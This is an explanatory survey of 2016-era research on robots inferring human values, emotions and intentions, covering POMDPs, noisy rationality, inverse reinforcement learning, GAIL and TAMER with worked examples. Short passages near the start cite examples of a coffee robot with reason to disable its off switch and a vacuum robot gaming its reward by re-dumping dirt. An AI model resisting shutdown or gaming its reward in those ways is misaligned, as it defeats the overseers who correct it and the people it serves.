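# How robots learned human values, emotion and intent from interaction: the state of the field in late 2016

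## What researchers wanted robots to learn about people

Human-robot interaction (HRI) is the field that studies and builds robots that deal directly with people, such as those that guide nursing-home residents to appointments or hand parts to factory workers. These robots need information about the people around them that no programmer can supply in advance. By late 2016, researchers in HRI and machine learning (the study of programs that improve from data) had developed a range of methods for getting that information from people's behavior.

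Suppose a robot serves an elderly man eggs at breakfast and he pushes the plate away. He may dislike eggs. He may have slept badly and want to be left alone for an hour. Or he may be making room for the newspaper and plan to eat the eggs in a minute. The robot's camera records the same arm movement in each case, but the right response differs. The robot should stop cooking eggs in the first case, keep out of his way for a while in the second, and leave the plate where it is in the third.

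In this literature, a person's values are everything they care about and how much, from a dislike of eggs to moral commitments, and they typically last for months or years. Affect is the umbrella term for emotions, moods and similar states, which come and go within minutes or hours. An intent is the goal a person is pursuing now, such as making room for the newspaper, and may last only a few seconds.

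A robot has to infer a person's values, emotions and intentions from other data, because no sensor measures them directly. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen, 2022) makes this point about intentions and mental states. Rosalind Picard, who named the field of affective computing, made it about emotion in *Recognizing and Expressing Affect*, a chapter of her book on the subject. A wearable computer can track heart rate and muscle tension all day, and may well find patterns in them better than a person can, but by "recognizing emotions" she did not mean measuring the emotion itself. Values pose a further difficulty, because even asking the person does not settle what they are. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell told Conn (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*, that what people ask for is only evidence of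 what they really want.

### Two research communities

*Computational Human-Robot Interaction*, a survey by Thomaz, Hoffman and Cakmak published in December 2016, gives the fullest picture of the HRI side. They searched several thousand papers from twelve journals and conferences, dating from January 2005 on, read 926 of them and kept 375. To be included, a paper had to contain a computational method, a social element and a robot. This ruled out studies that only measured how people reacted to a robot, and nearly all "Wizard of Oz" experiments, in which a hidden person operates the machine. The 375 are therefore mostly papers about robots that acted at least partly on their own.

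The survey has chapters on affect, human intentions and learning from human teachers, but none on values. The closest is the chapter on learning, which covers how a teacher's social signals help a robot learn a task. Thomaz and colleagues also left out the main machine-learning conferences, ICML and NIPS, and the main computer-vision ones, though they acknowledged that much of the work there was relevant. They also excluded papers that only used human behaviour as a database to learn from. These two exclusions probably ruled out most research on inferring values, so the survey is a good guide to roboticists' work on emotion and intent but not to research on values in any field.

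HRI grew quickly, from one conference and no dedicated journal in 2005 to three conferences and two journals by the time of the survey. Ten years later, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 86 studies of robots driven by large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce language). They found that these models are changing how robots interpret situations and adapt to people. They also judged the research to be largely exploratory, with set-ups and measures that vary widely between studies.

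The machine-learning side gained a research center in August 2016, when the University of California, Berkeley launched its Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence under Russell. Most of the money came from one grant of $5,555,550 over five years, described in Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* (2016). The grant was roughly two and a half times the total of Russell's other funding. Six of the seven founding co-investigators and collaborators were computer scientists, and the other, Tom Griffiths, was a psychologist. The proposed topics included learning values from text and video, and the problem that people are inconsistent. Open Philanthropy saw only a 50% chance that two years later the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation, which suggests that the subject looked unproven at the time.

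Russell wanted to change the usual practice of writing down an objective and having the machine pursue it. Popular Science's *UC Berkeley Is Investigating How To Design Robots* quoted him as saying that having designers specify the values "would probably be a disaster". He had set out an alternative that June in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, based on three principles: the machine's only purpose is to realise human values as far as possible, it starts out uncertain what those values are, and it learns about them by observing the choices people make.

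The argument depends largely on the robot's uncertainty about what people want. A robot with the fixed goal of fetching coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, since it cannot fetch coffee once someone turns it off. If the robot is instead unsure what people want, it can treat someone reaching for the switch as a sign that it was about to do something wrong, which gives it a reason to leave the switch alone.

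Value alignment means making a machine's goals match those of the people it serves. In an article Conn published on 12 December 2016, Russell compared the danger of getting this wrong to the story of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that. In the article's example, someone asks a household robot for a high-protein dinner when there is no meat in the house, and the robot cooks the cat because nothing in its programming indicates that the cat's sentimental value exceeds its nutritional value. A robot that had watched the household for a while would have had evidence of the cat's sentimental value. It would also learn from the morning routine that coffee matters a great deal to its owner, without adopting the goal of drinking coffee itself.

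Russell's essay is about machines cleverer than people, but his slides for a talk of the same year, *AI: The Story So Far*, extend the need for value alignment to much less capable systems that work around humans. The breakfast robot is one of those systems. The concerns of the two communities met here, and a few researchers belonged to both. Anca Dragan, one of the center's founding investigators, had published at the HRI conference on robot movements that people can easily interpret. She also co-wrote a paper that drew on Russell's principles. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned them into a game where human and robot earn the same reward but only the human knows what it is. It appeared at NIPS, one of the venues the HRI survey had left out.

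### Rewards, policies and hidden states

The communities were far apart but used much of the same mathematics. Central to it is the reward function, a rule that gives each situation or action a number for how good it is for someone. Researchers used it to represent a person's values formally. Writing a reward function by hand is harder than it looks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat a textbook example in which a vacuum robot earns reward for each act of cleaning up dirt. The robot gets the most reward by endlessly dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again.

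A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation. "When he sits down, pour the coffee" is part of one. A robot that has copied a person's policy may fail when someone rearranges the kitchen, whereas a robot with a reward function can still rank the outcomes and work out new actions.

To get from rewards to a policy, researchers generally described the task as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of acting step by step. An MDP consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available, the chances of moving from one state to another after each action, and the rewards. It usually also includes a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The best policy has the highest expected total discounted reward. An MDP assumes that the agent can see the full state, but the breakfast robot, which can see the plate and the cup, cannot see whether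 the man wants tea.

A partially observable MDP (POMDP) drops that assumption. Some relevant part of the state is hidden, and the agent receives only observations that depend on it. The agent therefore keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible hidden state, and chooses its actions based on that belief. After each observation, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the earlier probability of each hidden state by the probability of seeing this observation if that state were the true one, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

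Say the man has coffee on three mornings out of five and tea on the others, so the robot starts at 60% for coffee and 40% for tea. He opens the left-hand cupboard, which he does on 30% of coffee mornings and 90% of tea mornings. The products are 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for coffee and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for tea. Rescaled to add up to 1, they give tea a probability of two in three, so the robot now predicts tea instead of coffee. If the hidden state can change between observations, as a mood can, the robot first estimates how it has probably changed and then applies the same rule.

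A POMDP also gives a robot a principled way to decide when to ask and when to act. Lauri and colleagues illustrate this with a standard puzzle in which an agent faces two doors, one hiding a treasure worth 10 points and the other a tiger worth −100. Listening loses the agent 1 point and indicates the correct door 85% of the time. Opening a door at once has an expected value of −45. After one listen, opening the more promising door still has an expected value of −6.5. If a second listen agrees with the first, the probability of being right rises to 97% and the expected value to about +6.7, which is more than the 2 points lost by listening. Asking the man whether he wants tea plays the same role as listening. It uses up a little of his patience, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a wrong guess would be.

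Robots had used this approach among people well before 2016. Pearl, an early assistant robot in a nursing home, guided residents to appointments and answered questions about the weather. Another system watched people with dementia wash their hands, tracked the stage they had reached and their hidden mental state, and chose between showing a prompt and calling a caregiver. Exact offline methods require so much computation that they can handle a few dozen states at most, according to Lauri and colleagues. A kitchen has far more, so Pearl and its successors relied on approximations.

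Researchers still want robots to learn what people intend. *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (2025) presents a person's intent as the hidden state of a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which faster methods approximate. A humanoid helping to carry a table might tilt it slightly to see how its partner responds, and keep its arms more compliant while it is unsure of the partner's intent. Where the hidden quantity is the person's reward function, earlier studies considered about ten possibilities or fewer, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) works with about 10<sup>400</sup>.

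### How rational to assume people are

Bayes' rule also needs the probability that a person with given preferences would do what the robot has just seen. The simplest assumption is that people always choose the best option. If the man prefers tea to coffee but once picks up the coffee by mistake, a robot making this assumption must wrongly rule out a preference for tea.

Noisy rationality, also known as Boltzmann rationality, is the usual repair. It assumes that people choose better options more often than worse ones, with probability proportional to exp(β × value):

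$$P(\text{option}) = \frac{\exp(\beta \times \text{value of that option})}{\text{sum of } \exp(\beta \times \text{value}) \text{ over all options}}$$

β measures how closely a person's choices follow the value of the options. With two options worth 1 and 0, a person at β = 0 chooses at random and takes the better one half the time. That rises to 73% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 5. Worse mistakes are also rarer than small ones. With a third option worth 0.9, a person at β = 5 takes the best option about 62% of the time, the one worth 0.9 about 38%, and the one worth 0 less than 0.5%.

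The choice of β also determines how quickly the robot becomes certain. Suppose it is weighing two hypotheses, that tea is worth 1 to this man and coffee 0, or the reverse. Each time he picks tea, the odds in favour of the tea hypothesis grow by a factor of exp(β), which is about 2.7 at β = 1 and 148 at β = 5. Starting from even odds, a robot that assumes β = 5 is 99% sure after one breakfast. If the man actually chooses at β = 1, there is a 27% chance that it will be 99% sure of the wrong hypothesis. Setting β too low slows learning, since a robot that assumes β = 1 needs five consistent mornings to become equally sure. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) shows in theory and experiment that overestimating β does particular harm to the inferred reward function.

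A robot also cannot infer both β and the values from choices alone, because doubling all the values and halving β leaves the formula's probabilities unchanged. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating β therefore requires a known reward function to calibrate against.

The best argument for using an exponential rather than some other curve rests more on ignorance than on psychology. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, start from a person who settles for good-enough choices, which on average fall short of the best by some fixed amount. Of the many patterns of choice that fit this description, the formula above is the one that adds no further assumptions, in the sense that it has the greatest entropy (the standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is). The smaller the shortfall, the larger the β. With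 options worth 1 and 0, β = 1 corresponds to an average shortfall of 0.27, and β = 5 to one of less than 0.01. This makes the formula a reasonable default when a robot has little information about someone. But the argument is not evidence that people actually err in this way, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points to rival models, common in marketing research, in which people choose the best option according to values that fluctuate at random.

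Even so, the default has lasted. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes it as the standard model of human choice when language models are trained on people's comparisons of the models' answers, usually with one fixed β for all the feedback. The paper proposes varying β so that comparisons likely to reflect a bias count for less.

In 2016 most methods for inferring values and intent assumed that people choose actions that serve their goals, either perfectly or with some error. A robot could use this assumption to infer why someone was reaching for a cup. Emotion recognition mostly did not rely on it, because people seldom frown in order to achieve something. Researchers on affect relied mainly on labelled examples. They collected recordings of faces, voices or heartbeats, labelled each with the name or rating of an emotion, and trained a program to predict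 the label for a new recording. Such a program learns to reproduce the labels, so its usefulness depends on whether they came from an actor's instructions, an onlooker's guess or the person's own report.

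## Inferring what people want from demonstrations

A demonstration is a recording of a person doing the task, and the most direct way for a robot to learn from it is to copy it. In behavioural cloning, a program treats each moment of the recording as an example and learns which action goes with which situation. The method is simple, but its errors compound. If a driving program trained this way drifts slightly towards the kerb, it reaches situations the human driver never got into, so the recordings don't show how to recover. Ho and Ermon (2016) noted in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that cloning tends to succeed only with large amounts of data.

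Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function that best explains observed behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, searching for a policy that earns as much of a given reward as possible. Russell defined the IRL problem in 1998. In his definition, as restated in Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), the inputs are measurements of an agent's behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of its environment. In practice, a robot needed demonstrations, a list of features (measured properties of a situation, such as the distance to the nearest person), and a Markov decision process with the rewards left blank. The output was a weight for each feature, which the robot could use to plan its own actions.

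Researchers infer a reward, rather than copying a policy directly, because a reward should still be useful in a rearranged kitchen. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Kathy Ge described an example of this transfer in autumn 2016, in course slides with the same title. Trainers walked a four-legged robot across a fairly simple board and labelled about 20 good footholds. The robot learned weights for 25 features of the ground, then planned its own steps across terrain it had never seen.

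### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

Suppose a care assistant shows a delivery robot how to get from the kitchen to the dining room while a resident sits in the corridor. Route A takes 4 steps and passes close to the resident once. Route B takes 6 steps and route C takes 8, and neither passes close to anyone. The robot assumes that the assistant's reward falls by some amount *a* with each step and by some amount *b* with each close pass.

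The assistant takes route B. If she always picks the route with the lowest total penalty, then 6*a* is less than 4*a* + *b*, so a close pass carries a larger penalty than two steps. The robot can conclude only this much about the resident, so the penalty for a close pass could equal that of 2.1 steps or 200.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first IRL algorithms in 2000, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* identifies this ambiguity as the key issue. They began by characterising every reward function for which a given policy is the best one. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture for robotics students, derives the condition. In every state, the action the person took must lead to next states that are at least as good, on average, as those that any other action leads to:

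$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \text{observed action})\,V(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \text{other action})\,V(s')$$

Here V(s′) is the total reward the person can expect from state s′ onwards. Because V is a weighted sum of the rewards, the condition is a set of linear inequalities, and a whole region of reward functions usually satisfies them. A reward function that is zero everywhere always satisfies them, because it makes every route, including B, equally good.

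To choose among the rewards that fit the observed policy, Ng and Russell preferred the one under which that policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. A limit on the size of the rewards keeps the margin finite, and an optional penalty favours rewards that are zero in most states. This gives a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

The rule produces a single answer, but that answer depends a lot on the rule. If both weights must lie between 0 and 1 and there is no extra penalty, one choice of B implies that a close pass is as bad as 4 steps, because that value makes B better than A and C by the same amount. If route C, which the assistant never took, were 20 steps long instead of 8, the same choice of B would imply that a close pass is as bad as 16 steps. A Brown University (2024) lecture calls the original algorithm impractical but an important first step,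 which seems fair.

More demonstrations do not necessarily help if the robot assumes the demonstrator is perfect. Suppose the assistant makes the trip ten times and takes A twice, B seven times and C once. All three routes can be optimal only if they have equal rewards, which requires *a* and *b* to both be zero. So the only reward function of this form that fits all ten trips is the useless one. Later researchers either gave up on finding the true reward or changed their assumptions about the demonstrator.

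### Matching what the demonstrator achieves

Abbeel and Ng took the first course. They assumed that the person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of state s and w their unknown weights. They then defined the feature expectations of a policy π as the discounted total of each feature that the policy collects on average:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\middle|\, \pi\right], \qquad \text{value of } \pi = w \cdot \mu(\pi)$$

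γ is the discount factor. The value of a policy depends on the policy only through μ. If the robot's feature expectations are the same as the person's, it does exactly as well as the person by the person's own standards, whatever those are. If they are within a distance ε, its value is within ε as well (given that the weights add up to at most 1 in size). In the corridor, ignoring the discount, the assistant averages 5.8 steps and 0.2 close passes a trip. A robot with the same averages pleases her equally whether she minds close passes a little or a lot.

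Their algorithm gets there by repeated guessing:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. Compute the best policy for those weights and add it to the list.
4. Stop when no choice of weights gives the demonstrator a margin above ε; otherwise return to step 2.

The robot can then choose randomly among the policies on the list, with probabilities that bring its averages close to the demonstrator's, or an engineer can inspect the policies and pick one. Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop ends after a limited number of rounds. How many demonstrations are enough depends on the number of features, not on the size of the world. But the guarantee is very cautious. With 15 features, a discount factor of 0.9 and 95% confidence, it requires about 19,000 demonstrations to get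 within a tenth of the highest possible value.

In their driving experiment, one demonstration of each driving style was enough. One of the two drove a simulated car on a busy highway for two minutes in each of five styles. The algorithm used 15 features, five for the car's position across the road and ten for the distance to the nearest car in its lane. In the "nice" style, the driver avoided collisions and preferred the right lane. Under the learned policy, the car spent 60% of its time in the right lane, as it had in the demonstration, and almost never collided. In the "nasty" style, the driver hit as many cars as possible, and the algorithm learned a large positive weight on collisions, because the method reproduces the demonstrator's apparent wishes whether they are good or bad.

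Abbeel and Ng judged the driving styles by eye because there was no true reward to score them against, and they acknowledged that the weights might not be the driver's real ones. The demonstrator had to be trying to maximise some reward built from the listed features, but did not have to do so perfectly. However, a robot that matches an imperfect demonstrator also reproduces the imperfections.

### Keeping many rewards in play

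Ramachandran and Amir objected to picking a single reward function, since a typical IRL problem contains too little information to determine one. They gave each candidate reward a probability and updated it by Bayes' rule, treating the person's actions as evidence. They used noisy rationality to calculate the chance of each action under each candidate, making it proportional to exp(α × Q*), where α is their name for β. Q* is the total reward the person can expect from taking the action now and acting as well as possible afterwards. They allowed for mistakes by the demonstrator, but still assumed that she is pursuing reward rather than exploring, and that her way of acting does not change over time.

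Suppose the robot starts out considering it equally likely that the penalty for a close pass is 1 or 5, where each step has a penalty of 1 and α is 1. The assistant would take route B on 26% of trips if the close-pass penalty were 1 and on 84% if it were 5. After seeing her take B once, the robot gives the higher penalty a probability of 76%. After all ten trips, that probability is about 98%. The two trips along route A are strong evidence against the higher penalty but do not rule it out.

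Real problems have a continuous range of candidate rewards, so Ramachandran and Amir's program took a random walk through the range, spending more time where the probability was higher, and averaged the rewards it visited. They proved that a robot loses the least on average by acting on this average reward. They also showed that Ng and Russell's algorithm is a special case, which returns the single most probable reward when the demonstrator is perfect, her whole policy is known, and the starting assumption is that most rewards are close to zero.

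In tests on random artificial problems with between 10 and 1,000 states, the Bayesian method estimated the true rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's method and produced better policies. The demonstrators were programs, such as one that had stopped learning slightly short of the best policy, so the tests provide little evidence about human error. The method also proved hard to scale, and Gleave and Toyer (2022) wrote in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it had still worked only in relatively simple environments.

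### The maximum-entropy method

By 2016 the usual starting point for new work was a method from Carnegie Mellon University. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the learner's average features match the demonstrator's. Many different mixtures of behaviour can satisfy that requirement. They chose the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that adds no preference beyond what the averages imply. The resulting formula is noisy rationality again, applied to whole paths:

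$$P(\text{path}) = \frac{\exp(-\text{cost of the path})}{\text{sum of } \exp(-\text{cost}) \text{ over all paths}}$$

The program fits the weights by comparing its predicted averages with the real ones. With both weights at zero, the formula gives each corridor route a one-in-three chance, which predicts an average of 6 steps and 0.33 close passes per trip. The assistant's real averages were 5.8 and 0.2. Both predictions are too high, so the program raises both penalty weights a little and compares again, repeating this until the averages match.

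With three routes, we can solve for *a* and *b* directly. She took B seven times as often as C, and B is two steps shorter, so exp(2*a*) = 7 and *a* is about 0.97. She took B 3.5 times as often as A, so exp(*b* − 2*a*) = 3.5 and *b* is about 3.20. One close pass is therefore as bad for her as about 3.3 extra steps. A perfect demonstrator could have produced these ten trips only by not caring at all, but under this model they are enough to determine how she weighs close passes against extra steps.

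With the same inferred penalty for passing close to a resident, the model predicts that in another corridor, where avoiding the resident takes four extra steps instead of two, the assistant would walk past closely two times in three. A robot that minimises steps plus penalties would always take route B in the original corridor. By that measure it would do better than she did, since route B is equivalent to 6 steps and her trips averaged 6.5. This improves on copying her if her trips along A and C were mistakes. But if she took A because she was in a hurry on those mornings, the robot has inferred her preferences incorrectly.

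Ziebart and colleagues assigned probabilities to whole paths instead of single actions because choosing one action at a time can favor some equally good paths over others. Take three equally good paths to a destination, two of which share their first stretch of road. If the driver chooses at each junction, as in the Bayesian model, the path that branches off alone gets 50% and the other two get 25% each, only because of where the roads split. The path formula gives each path a third. The formula is exact only where actions have predictable results, and otherwise needed an approximation. Ziebart's later version, maximum causal entropy, addressed this limitation.

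Their data came from 25 taxi drivers doing their jobs in Pittsburgh. They matched GPS records of more than 100,000 miles of driving over 12 weeks to a map of over 300,000 road segments. Each route had 22 features, such as miles of each type of road and the number of hard left turns. They trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted the routes of 7,403 others from the start and destination. On average, the predicted route shared 79% of its distance with the real one. A model using junction-by-junction choices reached 77%, a margin-based method 75%, and predicting the fastest route 72%. The differences were statistically significant but not large. The drivers were predictable mostly because they wanted to get there quickly, and IRL improved the predictions modestly by accounting for things like turns and types of road.

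### From taxi routes to robot arms in 2016

A taxi's map and the effect of each turn are known in advance. A robot arm pouring almonds into a cup has neither advantage, and nobody can list all its possible movements to compute the sum in the formula. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) tackled these problems in *Guided Cost Learning*, using a two-armed research robot called the PR2. They also replaced the weighted sum of hand-picked features with a neural network that took the gripper's position and speed as input.

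The method repeats three steps. First, the robot tries a few movements with its current controller. The program then adjusts the cost network to give the human demonstrations a lower cost than the robot's own attempts, which it uses to estimate the sum over all movements. Finally, it slightly improves the controller under the new cost. As the controller improves, more of the robot's attempts are movements with a low current cost, which are the most informative for estimating the sum.

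Finn and colleagues tested their method on two tasks, using 25 to 30 demonstrations of each in which people guided the robot's arm by hand. In the first task, the robot had to slide a plate gently into a slot in a dish rack. When they had first tried writing a cost function for this task themselves, the robot cracked a plate. In the second, the robot had to pour almonds into a cup that it could locate only by camera. They compared their method with relative entropy IRL, an earlier method that also learns from sample movements but does not improve them as it learns. They also tested whether the learned cost alone was enough to train a new controller for a new target position.

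| Task | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning, its own controller | New controller trained on the learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate into rack | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring almonds | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, without a neural network | 0% | 0% | not tested |

These were strong results for a real arm, and they show that the neural network was essential for pouring. But the last column matters most for IRL, because the reward is supposed to be the part that transfers, and in the harder task it mostly did not. The controller did well at new cup positions only when the robot kept learning the cost there too. Finn and colleagues concluded that their costs explained complex demonstrations "only locally", and that a robot could still learn such tasks by keeping the policy and discarding the cost.

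Ho and Ermon proved that running IRL and then reinforcement learning on the resulting reward is equivalent to finding a policy that visits each combination of state and action about as often as the demonstrator does. Anyone who only wants a policy can therefore search for it directly, without computing a reward.

Their method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains two neural networks, a policy and a discriminator, against each other. The discriminator receives pairs of states and actions and learns to classify each as the demonstrator's or the policy's. The policy receives reward for pairs that the discriminator misclassifies as the demonstrator's. As the policy improves, the discriminator has to detect subtler differences, until ideally none remain.

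Ho and Ermon tested it on nine simulated control tasks. Scores from four of them, where higher is better, show the range of results:

| Task and number of demonstrations | Random actions | Behavioural cloning | Feature matching | GAIL | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg), 4 | 14 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Ant (four legs), 4 | −70 | 1,612 | −2,053 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid, 80 | 123 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
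| Reacher (simple arm), 4 | −43 | −11 | not tested | −67 | −4 |

On the humanoid, GAIL matched the demonstrator with 80 demonstrations, while cloning reached only about 60% of that level with 240. The exception was the Reacher task, where, given four demonstrations, cloning did well and GAIL did worse than random actions.

The demonstrators in all nine tasks were programs that Ho and Ermon had trained on the true reward. They were consistent and nearly perfect, and their bodies were identical to the learner's. A person showing a robot how to lay a table is less consistent, makes more mistakes and has a different body. GAIL also needed a lot of practice, though few demonstrations. The humanoid took 75 million actions in training, which would keep a real robot moving for 43 days at 20 actions a second.

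GAIL also doesn't produce a reward that a robot could use elsewhere. If training succeeds completely, the discriminator can no longer distinguish the policy from the demonstrator, so it gives every state-action pair a 50% probability of coming from the demonstrator. Used as a reward, this constant explains any behaviour equally well, just as Ng and Russell's zero reward does.

### What held IRL back

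Finn and colleagues' survey of earlier work shows how much detail people had to put into the features by hand. To learn table tennis, one group had included the distance from the ball to the opponent's elbow. University of Washington (2020) lecture slides describe a robot that learned to carry a cup upright without passing over electronics. Its designers supplied about 95 features, including whether each object was electronic. Designers who supply features like these have already specified much of what matters, and the demonstrations only determine how much each feature matters. The reward cannot include anything missing from the list. The delivery robot has no feature for whether the resident is asleep, so if this affects the assistant's route, the robot can only treat the effect as noise.

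Neural networks removed some of this work but made the ambiguity worse, because a more flexible cost function can fit the same demonstrations in more ways. Finn and colleagues had to assume that costs change smoothly over time and fall steadily as the task progresses. The second assumption makes sense for putting a plate in a rack, but probably not for keeping someone company. They tried to learn costs directly from camera images, but the problem was too ambiguous to solve.

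Computation was a further obstacle. To judge a candidate reward, a robot has to work out how someone with that reward would behave, which is a full planning problem. Most early methods solved this problem for every candidate they tried. In a survey of the field, Arora and Doshi (2018) list the way this computation grows with problem size as one of the main challenges. Guided cost learning and GAIL avoided complete re-planning, but only by having the robot practise during learning, which is slow on real hardware and may be unsafe near people.

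Demonstrations were also scarce, and small samples give unstable estimates. If the care assistant had taken route C twice and B six times, a change in one trip out of ten, the estimated penalty for a close pass would have been 4.0 steps instead of 3.3. Gleave and Toyer point to a deeper problem: rewards that match throughout the demonstrations may differ in states that no demonstration reached, and more recordings of the same routine do not help with that. A household robot is most likely to need its own judgement in those states, such as when a resident falls in the corridor.

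The evidence that IRL could recover human values was thin. Only the taxi study used ordinary behaviour from many people, and it inferred preferences about roads. The other experiments inferred the goals of programs, of researchers at a driving simulator, or of people guiding a robot arm through one task. All of them treated the demonstrator as acting normally, not as a teacher choosing what to show, and none modelled systematic human error.

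### Demonstrations in 2025 and 2026

Direct copying has since become the main way robots learn from people. The best-known general-purpose robot models of 2025 learned chiefly by behavioural cloning, from large collections of demonstrations that people recorded by operating robots remotely. Large, varied collections reduce the old problem of compounding errors because they include more of the awkward situations a robot can drift into, along with examples of how people recovered from them.

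The 2016 work on imitation has lasted better than the hope of inferring a person's values. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) describes GAIL as the best-known method of its kind, with several successors. Some of these learn from a record of changing states, without the demonstrator's actions. Another, adversarial IRL, restructures the discriminator so that a reusable reward can be extracted from it. Gleave and Toyer report that it scaled to simulated control tasks like those Ho and Ermon used.

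Theorists have also answered part of the question that Ng and Russell raised. An observer who knows the best policy for the same reward in each of two environments that work differently enough can determine that reward, apart from a constant added everywhere. One environment is not enough, even if the observer knows the best policy there completely. This is a reason for the delivery robot to watch the assistant in several buildings instead of many times in one corridor.

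IRL remains in use, mostly as one tool among several. In *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Roy (2024) reviews it alongside learning from people's preferences and from language, and finds no universal solution to specifying rewards. Ng and Russell's condition is still standard material, taught for example in Oh's 2026 robot-learning course at Seoul National University.

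## Learning from praise, comparisons and stories

To demonstrate a task, a person has to be able to do it, often by steering a robot with more joints than anyone can control at once. Judging the result is usually easier. Almost anyone can see that a simulated helicopter has crashed, even though few people can fly one. For this reason, Knox and Stone (2009) argued in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* for letting people train machines through approval and disapproval alone.

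### Training by approval

Their system, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), gave the trainer two keys, one for good and one for bad. The program fitted a model of the trainer's key presses, written Ĥ(s, a), which predicts how much approval action *a* will get in state *s*. It repeated a short cycle:

1. Check for a key press since the last step. If there is none, leave the model alone, because the trainer may have looked away.
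2. Subtract the model's prediction from the press, and adjust the model to shrink this error.
3. Predict the approval for each action now available, and take the action with the highest prediction.

Suppose the breakfast robot predicts an approval of 0.2 for clearing the plate and 0.1 for waiting. It clears the plate, and the man presses "bad", which counts as −1, so the error is −1.2. If the program corrects a tenth of the error each time, the prediction for clearing falls to 0.08, and next time the robot waits. Knox and Stone found that their programs needed no other exploration, since a trainer's disapproval eventually lowers the predicted approval of a bad action below that of some alternative.

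Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards far into the future, but TAMER uses only the approval for the next action, on the assumption that the trainer has already considered the future. Course slides from UT Austin describe this as setting the discount factor to zero, which leaves the simpler problem of predicting labels from examples.

Timing was a complication, because people need a moment to react and a fast program may have taken several more actions by then. Knox and Stone chose a probability density f for the trainer's delay and divided the credit for each press among recent actions. An action that began t₁ seconds before the press and ended t₀ seconds before it gets

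$$\text{credit} = \int_{t_0}^{t_1} f(x)\,dx$$

In their faster task, each action lasted about 0.15 seconds, and they assumed that any delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If a press arrives just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris. Another 19 trained it on Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth between two hills to build up enough speed to climb out. At least a quarter of the trainers on each task could not program. By their third game, the Tetris programs cleared an average of 66 lines per game, while Knox and Stone's own attempt with a standard learning algorithm had reached about 30 after hundreds of games. The best automatic methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. On Mountain Car, TAMER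 did better than a well-tuned standard program for the first five attempts and about as well afterwards.

Human approval therefore helped most at the start. The experimenters also told trainers to aim for the highest game score, so the trainers taught that objective rather than their own preferences. TAMER learned which actions a trainer approves of, not which outcomes the trainer wants, so in a rearranged kitchen it would have the same weakness as a copied policy.

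### "Right" and "wrong" as evidence

Other researchers combined human feedback with a reward from the task itself, so they had to decide how many points a "yes, that's right" was worth. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues objected in *Policy Shaping* (2013) that any such number is arbitrary. When they tuned a method of this kind to compare with their own, the best value was 100 points in one game and 1 point in another.

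They proposed treating the label as evidence about which action is correct. They assumed that the teacher knows the right action, but that each label matches it only with probability C. If Δ is the number of "right" labels an action has received minus the number of "wrong" ones, the probability that it is a good action is

$$P(\text{good}) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

With C = 0.8, two "right" labels make an action 94% likely to be good. With C = 0.55, the same two labels give only 60%, and at C = 0.5 feedback has no effect. The program also learns from the task's own reward and combines the two sources by multiplying their probabilities. For example, if the program's experience gives turning left a 70% probability and turning right 30%, and a teacher with C = 0.8 has once called turning left wrong, the products are 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for left and 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for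 right, so the program now slightly favours right.

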